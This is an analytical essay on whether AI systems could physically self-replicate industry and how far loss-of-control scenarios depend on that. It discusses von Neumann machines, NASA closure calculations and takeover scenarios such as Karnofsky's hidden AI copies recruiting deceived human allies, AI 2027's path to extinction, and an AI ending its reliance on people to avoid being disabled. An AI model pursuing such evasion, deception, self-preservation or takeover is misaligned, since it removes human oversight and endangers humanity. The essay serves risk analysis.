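# How feasible is physical self-replication as a pathway for AI loss of control?

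## What physical self-replication means

Physical self-replication occurs when a machine system makes a working copy of itself from materials and energy it obtains on its own. Some accounts of how people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that AI systems will one day run mines, power stations and factories without human workers, and will use them to build more. This raises the questions of whether AI systems could come to run machines that build more machines without people, and whether loss of control depends on it.

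Physical self-replication and loss of control could each happen without the other. Engineers might build an industry that reproduces itself while the AI systems running it still follow human instructions. AI systems might also escape human control while still depending on people to make every chip they use.

People link physical self-replication to AI loss of control because AI needs hardware. Models run on chips that eventually fail, in buildings powered by grids that repair crews maintain. While that remains so, AI systems depend on people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a research note, which its publisher calls rough, from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could, other things equal, bring a takeover sooner.

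### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Published definitions differ mostly over how hard it must be to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, applies the term more loosely to any case in which people cannot count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. An episode that lasted a few days before engineers shut the system down and cheaply repaired the damage might meet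 the panel's definition, but it would not meet the stricter one.

Physical machines matter mainly because they affect whether people can regain control of AI systems. That depends partly on what people still hold, such as control over a data centre's power or the supply of replacement chips. Cutting off either would have much less effect on AI systems with their own power stations and chip factories.

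The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use these to undermine human control, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Physical self-replication is a capability, so evidence that a system could build factories would not show whether it would use them against anyone.

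The report also lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion, evasion of oversight and "autonomous replication and adaptation". Replication here means that an AI system creates or maintains copies of itself, for example by moving its code to new hardware. Mining, manufacturing and power generation are not on the list, but the list is explicitly incomplete, so their absence doesn't show that physical production is irrelevant.

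 The report's writers did, however, manage to describe loss of control at length without bringing in machines that build machines.

### Copying software and copying machines

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Copying the model means transferring that file to another computer and starting it there. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that some models can already complete the whole sequence in simplified tests, and that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. This kind of copying relies on existing services. For example, the test tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) include passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

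A model that copies itself to a data centre or a TV box uses hardware that someone has already built. If it spread to every such box in the world, it would not increase the number of boxes. Its copies could multiply until they filled the hardware within reach. After that, their number would depend on how fast someone built more computers, and it would fall if nobody replaced the ones that broke.

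Software copying can still make control harder to regain because, as Zhou and Freeman point out, people cannot shut off copies on scattered devices from one central point. But an AI's ability to copy files is not evidence that it can build the computers that store them.

### Von Neumann's kinematic machine

The theory of machines that copy themselves goes back to lectures the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1948 and 1949. Such a machine needs a description of itself to work from, which creates an apparent paradox. If the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

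Von Neumann's best-known answer is an imaginary device, the kinematic machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe its working roughly as follows:

1. The machine sits in a "sea", or stockroom, of loose parts. It has an arm, it can move about, and it carries a tape of instructions.
2. Following the tape, it picks up a part and tests it. If the part is of the wrong kind, the machine throws it back and tries another.
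3. Once it has the right part, it finds the next one in the same way and joins the two. It continues until it has built a duplicate of its own body, with a blank tape.
4. It copies its own tape onto the blank one.
5. The last instruction on the tape switches the duplicate on.

A self-replicating machine might need only eight kinds of part. Four handle signals. One of these produces signals, and the other three combine incoming signals by simple logical rules. The four mechanical parts are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that fuses two parts together and a device that cuts them apart. Simple tests can distinguish the parts; for example, a muscle contracts when stimulated and a girder does nothing. The tape is made of girders. A girder that sticks out at a joint stands for 1 and a missing girder stands for 0, so copying the tape is also an assembly task.

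The paradox disappears because the machine uses the tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* (2020) divides the design into three units. A building unit makes whatever a tape describes, a copying unit duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. Call the three units together M and the tape that describes them d(M). The building unit follows d(M) to make a second M. The copying unit then duplicates d(M) to complete the copy, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself.

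There is no logical obstacle to a machine that makes a full copy of itself. Von Neumann's formal demonstration, however, concerned a different model, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. As Freitas and Zachary (1981) note in a conference paper on lunar factories, he described the kinematic machine only informally and died in 1957 without having designed it in full. A building unit that can make anything a tape describes can make other products as well as copies of itself, which makes the idea interesting for manufacturing. Replication alone requires much less, and Freitas and Merkle quote the judgement that such generality is "absurdly overkill" for that purpose.

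Von Neumann's machine would be hard to build because the design assumes a stockroom already filled with finished parts. It leaves out mining ore, refining metal and winding motor coils. The geneticist Lionel Penrose, whose criticism Freitas and Merkle report, thought the machine's body would need at least 32,000 parts, probably including vacuum tubes, motors and batteries. Making each of those takes a long chain of other machines. Von Neumann also postponed the question of energy, thinking he might later add a battery to the list of parts. The machine has no way to maintain itself, so damage from its surroundings could easily disable it, as Taylor and Dorin observe.

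Von Neumann said in 1949 that the problem of self-replication depends heavily on the choice of parts. If they are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A robot that attaches a ready-made arm to a ready-made body has copied itself only in a limited sense, because other machines and people did nearly all the work. If the parts are too small, the designer gets stuck on questions that come before the problem of replication.

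The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse made the same point in terms closer to engineering. *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes his 1967 proposal. Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for the environment a self-replicating system needs in order to work, including the raw materials, energy, information, prefabricated parts and tools it must supply. The more elaborate the frame a replicator needs, the less autonomous it is. This seems a better way to think about real machines than a yes-or-no test, since any machine can count as self-replicating if its environment supplies enough of what replication requires.

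### A machine, a factory or an industry

People use the term self-replication for systems of three very different sizes. The share of the work of producing and supplying parts that happens inside the system varies with its size.

A single machine might copy itself, as in von Neumann's design. If it is supplied with finished parts, it only has to assemble them. Otherwise it would also have to mine, smelt and refine its materials, machine and wire the parts, and make its own electronics.

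A factory might copy itself by dividing those jobs among specialised equipment. Freitas and Zachary describe one such design from a 1980 NASA summer study. A 100-ton seed, or starting set of machines, would land on the Moon. Paving robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for the floor, while mining robots dug more soil from a pit around the site and carried it in. A chemical section would extract the useful elements, a fabrication section would turn them into parts, tools and electronics, and an assembly section would build working machines from the parts. The factory would also have a computer and an energy plant. It would have to make its own parts from soil instead of taking them from a stockroom that someone else had filled.

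The same paper distinguishes replication, which produces a second complete unit, from growth, which adds mass to an existing one. The lunar factory was to grow outward from its seed until it reached a planned adult size. The distinction matters less for AI than it might appear to, because an industry that doubles its capacity gains as much by extending old factories as by building new ones.

An industry might be able to copy itself even though no single machine or factory in it could. For example, one plant makes bearings, another uses them to make motors, and a third uses the motors in machine tools that it supplies to the first two. Most current arguments about AI concern replication on this scale. Forethought expects that individual robots "probably won't be able to replicate themselves", and describes an array of robots and other machines, spread over a set of factories, that make parts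 for other machines in the array and together would produce everything in it.

The most basic reason for thinking on this scale is that a self-replicating industry already exists, if people count as part of it. Freitas and Merkle quote Evan Malone's remark that technological civilisations, made up of humans and machines together, are already self-replicating. The world's machine tools and chip factories were all produced by an economy of such equipment and the people who work with it. Nobody therefore has to invent a replicator from nothing, but it remains open whether machines could take over everything that people now do in the existing one.

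An industry also doesn't have to meet the hardest requirement for the smaller systems, which is fitting every process into one body or onto one site. AI systems could start with existing factories rather than with a seed in an empty place. In Forethought's account, they first direct human workers in those factories. Robots then take over more of the physical tasks as they improve, until robots and other machines can do all of the work, including making more robots. Something like the single self-copying device appears only at a later stage of that account, with machines on a very small scale.

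This makes the claim easier to believe because it relies on processes that demonstrably work. But it relies on all of those processes, which makes it harder to believe. An industry without people would still need every input its factories use, and a shortage of one could delay production of many others.

Closure is the degree to which a system can supply everything needed to build and run a copy of itself. Vitamin parts are components, such as computer chips, that a partly self-replicating system cannot make and must get from outside, much as a body must get vitamins from food. They could also be a means of control. Freitas and Merkle see a source of safety in designs that keep a replicator physically separate from a vital resource, because whoever holds the resource can stop the copying. Doubling time is how long a stock of machines, or an output, takes to double. It would largely determine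 how long people had to act after a small industry first ran without them and before it became very large.

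## What loss-of-control scenarios require of machines

Accounts of how people could lose control of AI assume very different amounts of machinery. In some, people still mine ore, repair power lines and make chips, but AI systems decide what happens. In others, everyone is dead and machines must do all that work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment, and holds that each needs its own argument. Disempowered people might be alive and even prosperous, so they could still do the physical work.

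Loss-of-control scenarios differ in how physically independent the AI systems are. The systems might hold power while people do the physical work, use robots and factories that people built for them, survive human extinction, or expand without limit. A single scenario can pass through all of these in turn.

### Power without robots

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems without bodies could defeat all of humanity. By defeat he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether they would try, and he doesn't assume that they are much cleverer than people. The argument goes roughly like this:

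1. Someone trains an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do.
2. Training takes far more computing power than running. On estimates Karnofsky takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computing power that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware, and they find ways to run on less of it. Their number could reach billions.
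4. People could still switch off the servers, so copies that act together against people need property where they can operate safely. Karnofsky calls this an "AI headquarters". Human allies, won over by money, deception or threats, could rent it in their own names.
5. From there the AI systems recruit more allies, build factories and weapons, or take over other people's equipment, until they can overpower everyone else.

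AI-run factories appear only in the last step. Until then, the AI systems use chips, electricity and buildings from the ordinary economy, and they can remotely operate any robots people have built.

The fourth step seems the weakest. Karnofsky estimates that running several hundred million copies would take as much computing power as training the system did, which is a lot to rent without anyone noticing. He answers that the copies could spread over many sites, or stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work. He calls the details speculative and relies on the general argument that such a large and skilled population would probably find some way to avoid shutdown.

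Others also think AI systems could rule through people. Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while depending on people for key physical tasks. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects an irrecoverable loss of control years before extinction, through economic competition or "psychological parasitism".

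In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory notes that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The deaths came to about 0.01% of the population, so taking control can require far less killing than extinction would. The example is much weaker evidence about a conqueror with no hardware of its own, because Germany had already built its bombers.

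AI systems that ruled in this way would still need people, which would give people some leverage. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how long that leverage might last. In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a share *m*, enough to sustain their labour and institutions. If they get less, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction θ of its full level, where θ ranges from 0 (full dependence on people) to 1 (full independence).

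Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and conflict costs it nothing. If it keeps everything, its output is proportional to θ. If it leaves people a sufficient share *x*, its output is proportional to 1 − *x*. It therefore gains from a deal only if *x* is below 1 − θ. People, for their part, are better off than they were before AI only if they get more than some share *h*. Both sides can gain only if:

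θ < 1 − (the larger of *m* and *h*)

For example, if *m* were 20% and *h* were 30%, no such deal would exist once the AI could reach 70% of full productivity alone. People could lose their leverage well before AI systems became fully independent. This seems right, but a single number for independence leaves out timing. An industry that lacked only new chips might run almost normally for years and then stop.

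Mohseni names two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the entire supply chain for computing without people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if an AI system had a strong goal of preserving itself, it might be rational for it to end its reliance on people and then prevent them from disabling it.

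### Robots and factories that people built

People might build the machines themselves, because robots are profitable or because a rival country is building them. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes this route in unusual detail. In one of its two endings, a fictional AI company keeps using a system that its safety team distrusts. That system's successor, Agent-5, becomes an adviser to powerful politicians, officials and military leaders. In the scenario, December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

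Agent-5 has no robot industry at that point. It avoids an open coup because people could probably still cut its power. The machines come later:

- **2028:** The United States and China, each afraid of the other, set up special economic zones for new factories. Displaced workers move there for high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.
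- **2029:** The American and Chinese AI systems arrange for a joint successor that serves their goals. The zones spread around the world, and only a few niche human industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy.
- **2030:** The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

The order is therefore loss of control, then robots, then extinction. AI 2027's own short summary gives the same order, with the biological attack coming only once there are enough robots.

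The scenario's main physical assumption is that existing industry can supply the seed. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that a company with superintelligent AI would probably buy car factories, or form partnerships with their owners, and convert them. The converted factories would make mining, construction, factory and humanoid robots. The company would need machine tools and ore-processing equipment too. At first it would pay people to do much of the work, including unskilled workers whom the AI would coach by phone. Kokotajlo expects producing so many robots to be a bigger bottleneck than learning to operate them.

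AI 2027 also assumes that the zones could double their output in about a year on their own, and faster while they trade with the human economy. One of its reference points is a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make car factories, or the steel, chips and machine tools that go into them, so the comparison gives a rough idea of speed but almost no information about closure. AI 2027 acknowledges that a robot economy as large as the human one would have to find its own materials and energy, and assumes that the robot economy's factories will have made enough mining equipment and solar panels by then.

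This route is easier for the AI systems because governments protect the factories. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a more hostile setting, where an AI secretly rules one country through human puppets. It builds robots there, perhaps within a year, and then attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. The AI has to grow its robot industry to nearly the size of the world economy while staying hidden, and chip factories are the main difficulty. Other countries could bomb it before it is ready, so speed matters much more than in AI 2027.

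### Surviving human extinction

If every human suddenly died, AI systems could no longer hire, deceive or command anyone to repair their hardware. They would need to meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, which is a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. These systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely without humans.

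Capability alone would not meet Cotra's definition. An AI system with the skills to run every power station would still fall short if people had kept doing the physical work and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra considers this an advantage, since she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate quickly once they can. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are.

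Cotra ties the definition to extinction because AI systems that killed the last person before they were self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us". The same reasoning doesn't apply to every takeover, because an AI that rules over living people can use their labour. She chose to forecast self-sufficiency partly because it is better defined than takeover, and she warns against delaying safety measures until AI systems have clearly reached it.

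AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses this dependence to argue against sudden extinction. It is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who said that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts argues that if this happened in something like today's society, the AI would probably not survive either, because data centres need a power grid that people run and repair. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most large AI models run on, also last only about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step and much of the know-how in the heads of individual engineers.

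AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might learn to do all this itself, but points out that the AI could only be confident after testing every part of the chain. People could notice those tests, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors than that it is lying about its goals. Without them, the AI would be risking its future on skills it had never used. The AI might instead persuade or enslave the people who have the skills until it had learned them. It would then have to control a large group spread across many countries, which looks harder than controlling a few chosen people.

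An AI might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. This is probably its least reassuring answer, since AI Impacts concedes that some people commit murder-suicide.

An AI that set out to kill everyone could need working machines before the last person died. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation notes that a disease with a 99.99% death rate would leave more than 800,000 people alive. His team concluded that the AI would need to take further action against the survivors, so it would have to keep running without human support while society collapsed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records a sceptical argument that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so a collapse would end the AI and leave some people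 alive.

### Survival, repair and growth

How quickly AI systems would fail without people depends first on their power source. Without operators and repair crews, electricity grids might collapse within days. Data centres that relied on grid power would then soon stop, and an AI that planned to build its own chip factory would have no electricity to begin construction.

Something much smaller than a data centre might survive. In one hypothetical case, the only AI system left is about as able as John von Neumann and runs on a single chip, with two remotely controlled robots and a solar panel, so it doesn't need a grid. The robots can build more robots from scrap and salvage chips and solar panels, with each extra chip and panel supporting another copy of the AI. Homes and data centres hold hundreds of millions of chips. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and chips might last for decades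 if the robots kept them cool and free of dust.

The copies could use that time to learn chipmaking. They could also choose a simpler process than today's factories use, such as drawing circuits with electron beams. This is far too slow for a commercial factory, but the AI systems could make up for it by building millions of electron-beam machines.

Someone who expects the grid to fail within days can accept that this might work, slowly and painfully, because the two arguments start from different equipment. It remains unclear whether the first AI systems with the necessary skills would fit on one salvaged chip or need a large cluster. One of the smaller obstacles is that some home solar systems switch off when the grid does, so the robots would have to rewire them.

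The thought experiment weakens the AI Impacts argument, I think fairly seriously, without defeating it.

 

An AI that had a small base with its own power could survive at first after killing everyone. The AI would still be taking a risk, because it would have to learn to make chips before the human-made ones it had salvaged wore out.

Bare survival, repair and growth therefore need very different amounts of industry. A few chips can run on a few solar panels. To keep a larger stock of chips constant, robots must replace each chip as it fails. That means replacing between a seventh and a fifth of the stock every year if chips last five to seven years, but only a thirtieth if they last 30 years. Salvage can meet this need for a while, but eventually the replacements have to come from new factories.

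Growth requires new factories sooner. Cotra notes that AI systems could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their software more efficient. To keep growing after that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and construct buildings and power sources.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) divides the task further into 21 technologies, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, resource acquisition, the upkeep of semiconductor factories and full self-replication. Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each would be to achieve with direct human help, with remote help, and with none, on Earth or in space. The scale ran from level 1, a few months to several years of work, to level 5, possibly more than a century.

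In four of the five runs, the difficulty ratings rose as human help fell, and self-replication and resource acquisition were among the hardest items. The fifth run reversed the order, rating space without people as the easiest setting. Yamakawa concludes that full independence would probably take more than 100 years at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten this considerably. He warns against placing much trust in the predictions, and they deserve little because the method can produce opposite results for the same question. The list of technologies is more useful than the ratings, although it includes ethical judgement by human standards, which an AI could presumably survive without.

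### Expansion without limit

Some scenarios continue after human extinction until machines have used most of the available matter and energy. In AI 2027, robots spread through the solar system and by 2035 have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a wider school of thought that includes *The Compendium* and expects most goals of a superintelligent AI to require abundant energy and computing. Such an AI might cover the Earth's surface with data centres and power plants.

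*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes AI populations that depend entirely on people, and so are limited by human survival, from sufficiently autonomous ones, which can keep expanding as people decline. Cotra thinks that growth over many orders of magnitude would also require new science, because AI systems would repeatedly exhaust their existing sources of power and materials. The hardware might eventually consist of microscopic machines that look nothing like today's chips.

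None of this has to exist when people lose control. Unlimited expansion doesn't have to be fast either, since an industry that doubled every 20 years would still become enormous if nothing stopped it. Fast doubling matters when people or rival AI systems could still intervene. *Why They Disagree* also records the objection that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway AI. Even if correct, this is an argument against unlimited expansion, not against the possibility of an AI that rules through human workers.

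### The requirements compared

The table uses four levels of requirement. "None" means AI systems need no physical self-replication, although they may need machines made by people. "Maintenance" means they can keep existing machines running with stored or salvaged parts. "Full closure" means they can make every part, including chips, from materials and energy they obtain themselves. "Fast doubling" means their industry doubles in about a year or less, as in AI 2027.

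| Scenario | Required when people lose control | Required later |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems hold power while people do the physical work | None | None, as long as people keep working |
| AI systems use robots and factories that people built | None | Maintenance, if people stop doing repairs; fast doubling, if opponents could destroy the machines first |
| AI systems survive human extinction | None, if extinction comes later; maintenance, if it comes at once | Full closure, before salvaged chips and parts run out |
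| AI systems expand without limit | None | Full closure; fast doubling, if people or rivals could still stop them |

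## How closure is defined and calculated

A factory has full closure if it can make every part of itself and its machines, down to the last screw, from materials and energy it obtains itself. Checking this is very laborious. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the method that the 1980 NASA summer study developed for its lunar factory.

### Matter, energy and information

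The study divides closure into three requirements:

- **Matter closure:** the system can obtain and work all the materials, and make and assemble all the parts, that a copy needs.
- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough energy, in the right form, to power the copying.
- **Information closure:** it can direct and control every process involved.

A system can meet one of these without the others. The NASA team considered a version of its factory in which machines on the Moon did all the physical work while people on Earth steered them. That factory would have matter closure, but it would stop if people stopped steering the machines. AI systems able to run every process in an industry would supply the information but would still need the matter and energy.

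A system can have closure and still take in ore and sunlight, as long as its machines obtain these themselves. A machine cut off from both could not copy itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

Full matter and energy closure is possible at least on a very large scale, because the present economy, including its workers, already builds its own factories. For information closure, Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which spread without anyone directing them, but only to computers that already exist.

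Another of their examples is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and produced finished cars, making nearly every part on site. But this closure covered only the cars, not the presses, furnaces and locomotives used to make them.

### Three tests and a design loop

Freitas and Gilbreath break each kind of closure down into three tests:

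1. **Qualitative closure:** can the system make every part?
2. **Quantitative closure:** can it make enough of each?
3. **Throughput closure:** can it make them fast enough?

Suppose a factory contains 100 electric motors and must copy itself within a year. If it cannot make motor bearings, it fails the first test. If it can make bearings but can extract enough metal for only 80 motors, it fails the second. If it has all the metal it needs but produces only 50 motors a year, it fails the third, although it would pass if its designers allowed two years.

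The team turned these tests into a design procedure. Designers start with a rough plan and ask whether the system can do each of eleven jobs for itself: assemble its machines, assemble their subassemblies, make the parts, extract the materials, mine the minerals, transport, inspect and store things, repair its subsystems, control them by computer and power them. If it can't do a job, they add a machine. They then ask whether the system can do each job in sufficient quantity and fast enough. Once the design passes every test, they repeat the process to remove equipment that the system doesn't need.

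Closure is difficult to reach because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, which lengthen the list of things the factory must make. For example, a factory that cannot make bearings needs a grinding machine. The grinding machine needs abrasive wheels and a coolant pump, and the pump needs seals, which may require a material that nothing else in the factory uses.

Whether it ever stops growing depends on an average. Suppose that the original plan contains *N* kinds of part and that making each kind requires, on average, *k* kinds that are not yet on the list. The first round adds *kN* kinds, making those adds *k*²*N* more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the additions shrink and the total settles at:

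*N* / (1 − *k*)

A list that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends at 2,000 if *k* is 0.5 and at 10,000 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* stays at 1 or more, the list never ends, and closure is impossible. A small reduction in *k* therefore shortens the list a great deal when *k* is close to 1.

In practice *k* should fall as the list gets longer, because a new machine consists largely of screws, shafts, motors and wire that the factory already makes. In a related argument, the NASA engineers Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro said that all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, and that even fewer machines are needed to make them, because many machines can make more than one kind. The argument seems sound, but it shows only that the list is finite, and the list could still cover something as large as the present world economy. Freitas and Zachary say that the minimum size of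 a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown.

Designers can lower *k* by reusing the same few parts and processes. Ellery (2016), in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, argues that minimising the variety of materials, parts and manufacturing processes is the only way to achieve closure. That is probably too strong for a whole economy, which has closure despite enormous variety, but it is a reasonable rule for a system that must fit on a rocket.

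### Calculating closure for materials

The supply of chemical elements is the part of the problem that researchers have quantified. Freitas and Zachary ask how much raw soil a factory must process to obtain the elements in one kilogram of product. When the product is another factory, this amount indicates how hard it is to copy the factory from that soil.

For each element *n*, the extraction ratio is:

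Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the product by mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the chemical plant extracts. A ratio of 10 means each kilogram of product requires 10 kilograms of soil to supply that element. The ratio is high if the element is rare in the soil, if the product contains a lot of it, or if extraction is inefficient.

Next, let R be the amount of soil that the factory actually processes per kilogram of product. If R is at least Rₙ, the factory obtains all it needs of element *n*. Otherwise it obtains only the fraction R/Rₙ. Total closure C is the sum, over all the elements, of what the factory obtains:

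C = Σ Oₙ × min(1, R/Rₙ)

To see how this behaves, take an imaginary machine that is 99% iron and 1% copper, and build it from the soil of the Moon's dark plains. The NASA study lists that soil as 13.2% iron and 14.4 parts per million copper, and assumes that the plant extracts 93% of each element. The ratios are:

- **Iron:** 0.99 / (0.93 × 0.132) ≈ 8.1
- **Copper:** 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144) ≈ 747

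If the factory processes 8.1 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, it gets all its iron and about a hundredth of its copper, so closure is 0.99 + 0.01 × (8.1/747), or just over 99%. Processing 100 kilograms would raise closure only to 99.1%. Reaching 100% takes 747 kilograms, about 92 times as much soil as is needed for 99%.

The calculation assumes that the plant extracts both elements from the same soil, one after the other, so the scarcest element alone determines how much soil it needs for full closure. If the plant could extract only one element from each load, the two ratios would have to be added together. This would make little difference here, but it could matter in a design with many scarce elements.

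The formula measures only whether the right elements are available. A factory that extracts enough silicon for its computers gets full credit for the silicon even if it cannot make chips. A score of 100% therefore does not show that the factory can make all its parts.

### The 1980 NASA lunar factory

The NASA team applied these tests to a seed with a mass of 100 tons, which was to make another 100 tons of its own components in one working year. The team chose 100 tons partly because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could land on the Moon, and partly because some equipment, such as the chemical plant, could not shrink much further without a redesign. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for the subsystems:

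| Subsystem | Mass (tons) | Power needed (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1.0 | No estimate |
| Five paving robots | 12.0 | Up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22.0 | Supplies the power |
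| **Total** | **63–146** | **470–11,500** |

The nominal power requirement was 1.7 megawatts. The design was a proof of principle on paper, and the study calls its numbers "only crude estimates". The ranges in the table are wide, and the one for chemical power spans a factor of nearly 30. The low total includes only 137 kilograms for fabricating parts, but *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, puts the equipment for making electronics alone at 7,000 kilograms.

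**Materials.** To find a list of elements that closed, the team began with the metals, building materials and electronics that the factory would contain. It added the chemicals needed to produce them, then the chemicals needed to produce those, until nothing new appeared. The result was 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 further process chemicals. Freitas and Zachary compare this design with two broader mixes of elements based on what American industry consumed, and calculate how much lunar soil each would take:

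| Composition of the machines | Elements | Soil per kg of product for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average non-fuel minerals used in the US, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industrial materials, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three pass 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil. Closing the remaining gap takes much more soil, for the same reason as the copper in the two-element example, and the paper advises that importing the last 5–10% may be cheaper.

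The extra soil also makes the test of speed harder to pass. The study used a trial value of 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. At that ratio, a 100-ton seed would have to process 4,000 tons of soil to copy itself in a year, and the chemical plant to do it would weigh between 15 and 76 tons. If the plant's mass grew in proportion to the soil it handled, a factory using all 84 elements would need a plant of roughly 1,100 to 5,700 tons to keep the same schedule. A plant that large could not fit in a 100-ton seed, so copying would have to take much longer. The team expected a factory that extracted all 84 elements to need roughly 100 to 1,000 years per copy.

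Hydrogen was the critical element in the simpler design. The factory needed it for water, ammonia and several acids, and at the trial value, a year's soil contained about 200 kilograms of it. The planned uses took 95% of this supply, so the design passed the quantitative test on paper, but only 5% was left for spills and other losses. The team acknowledged that a major leak could seriously endanger the whole system.

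**Parts.** The study offers only a plausibility argument for parts closure. A rigorous demonstration would have required listing every part in the seed and a way to make each one, which the team thought would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. The team instead guessed that a typical part weighs 0.1 kilograms, which gives about a million parts, and that the seed contains an average of 1,000 of each kind, which gives about 1,000 kinds. They then argued that four processes could make most of them: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour in thin sheets, drawing out fibres of molten rock, and cutting with lasers.

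The casting robot illustrates the throughput test. To produce a million parts in a year, at 100 parts per batch, it must finish 10,000 batches, or one about every 52 minutes, which leaves roughly 30 seconds to shape the mould for each part. The team judged this feasible because most parts would be simple or have a ready-made pattern. The estimate depends heavily on the guess of 0.1 kilograms per part, since parts half as heavy would halve the time available for each.

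**Energy.** The power supply was a disc-shaped roof of solar cells, 120 metres across, over the whole factory. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, another appendix, assumes that each square metre delivers 150 watts. The roof's area of about 11,300 square metres would therefore supply about 1.7 megawatts, matching the nominal requirement. If the factory needed 11.5 megawatts, the top of the estimated range, the roof would supply about 15% of it. The study's other lunar design, for a factory that builds separate copies of itself instead of growing outwards, might need gigawatts of power.

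The roof would also produce no power during the lunar night. Since the basic design couldn't store enough energy, the factory would stand idle half the time, and one working year would take two calendar years. After an initial working year of setup, doubling every working year would give 512 seed-equivalents by the end of the tenth working year, or 20 years after landing. New machines could speed this up by starting work as soon as they were ready, before a whole copy was complete. In the best case, the factory would then grow by a factor of about 2.7 per working year.

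**Information.** The team estimated that a description of the entire factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits easily on a phone. The likely obstacle was the control software, not storage. The team said the necessary machine intelligence was beyond the technology of 1980 but was something people expected to have within two or three decades.

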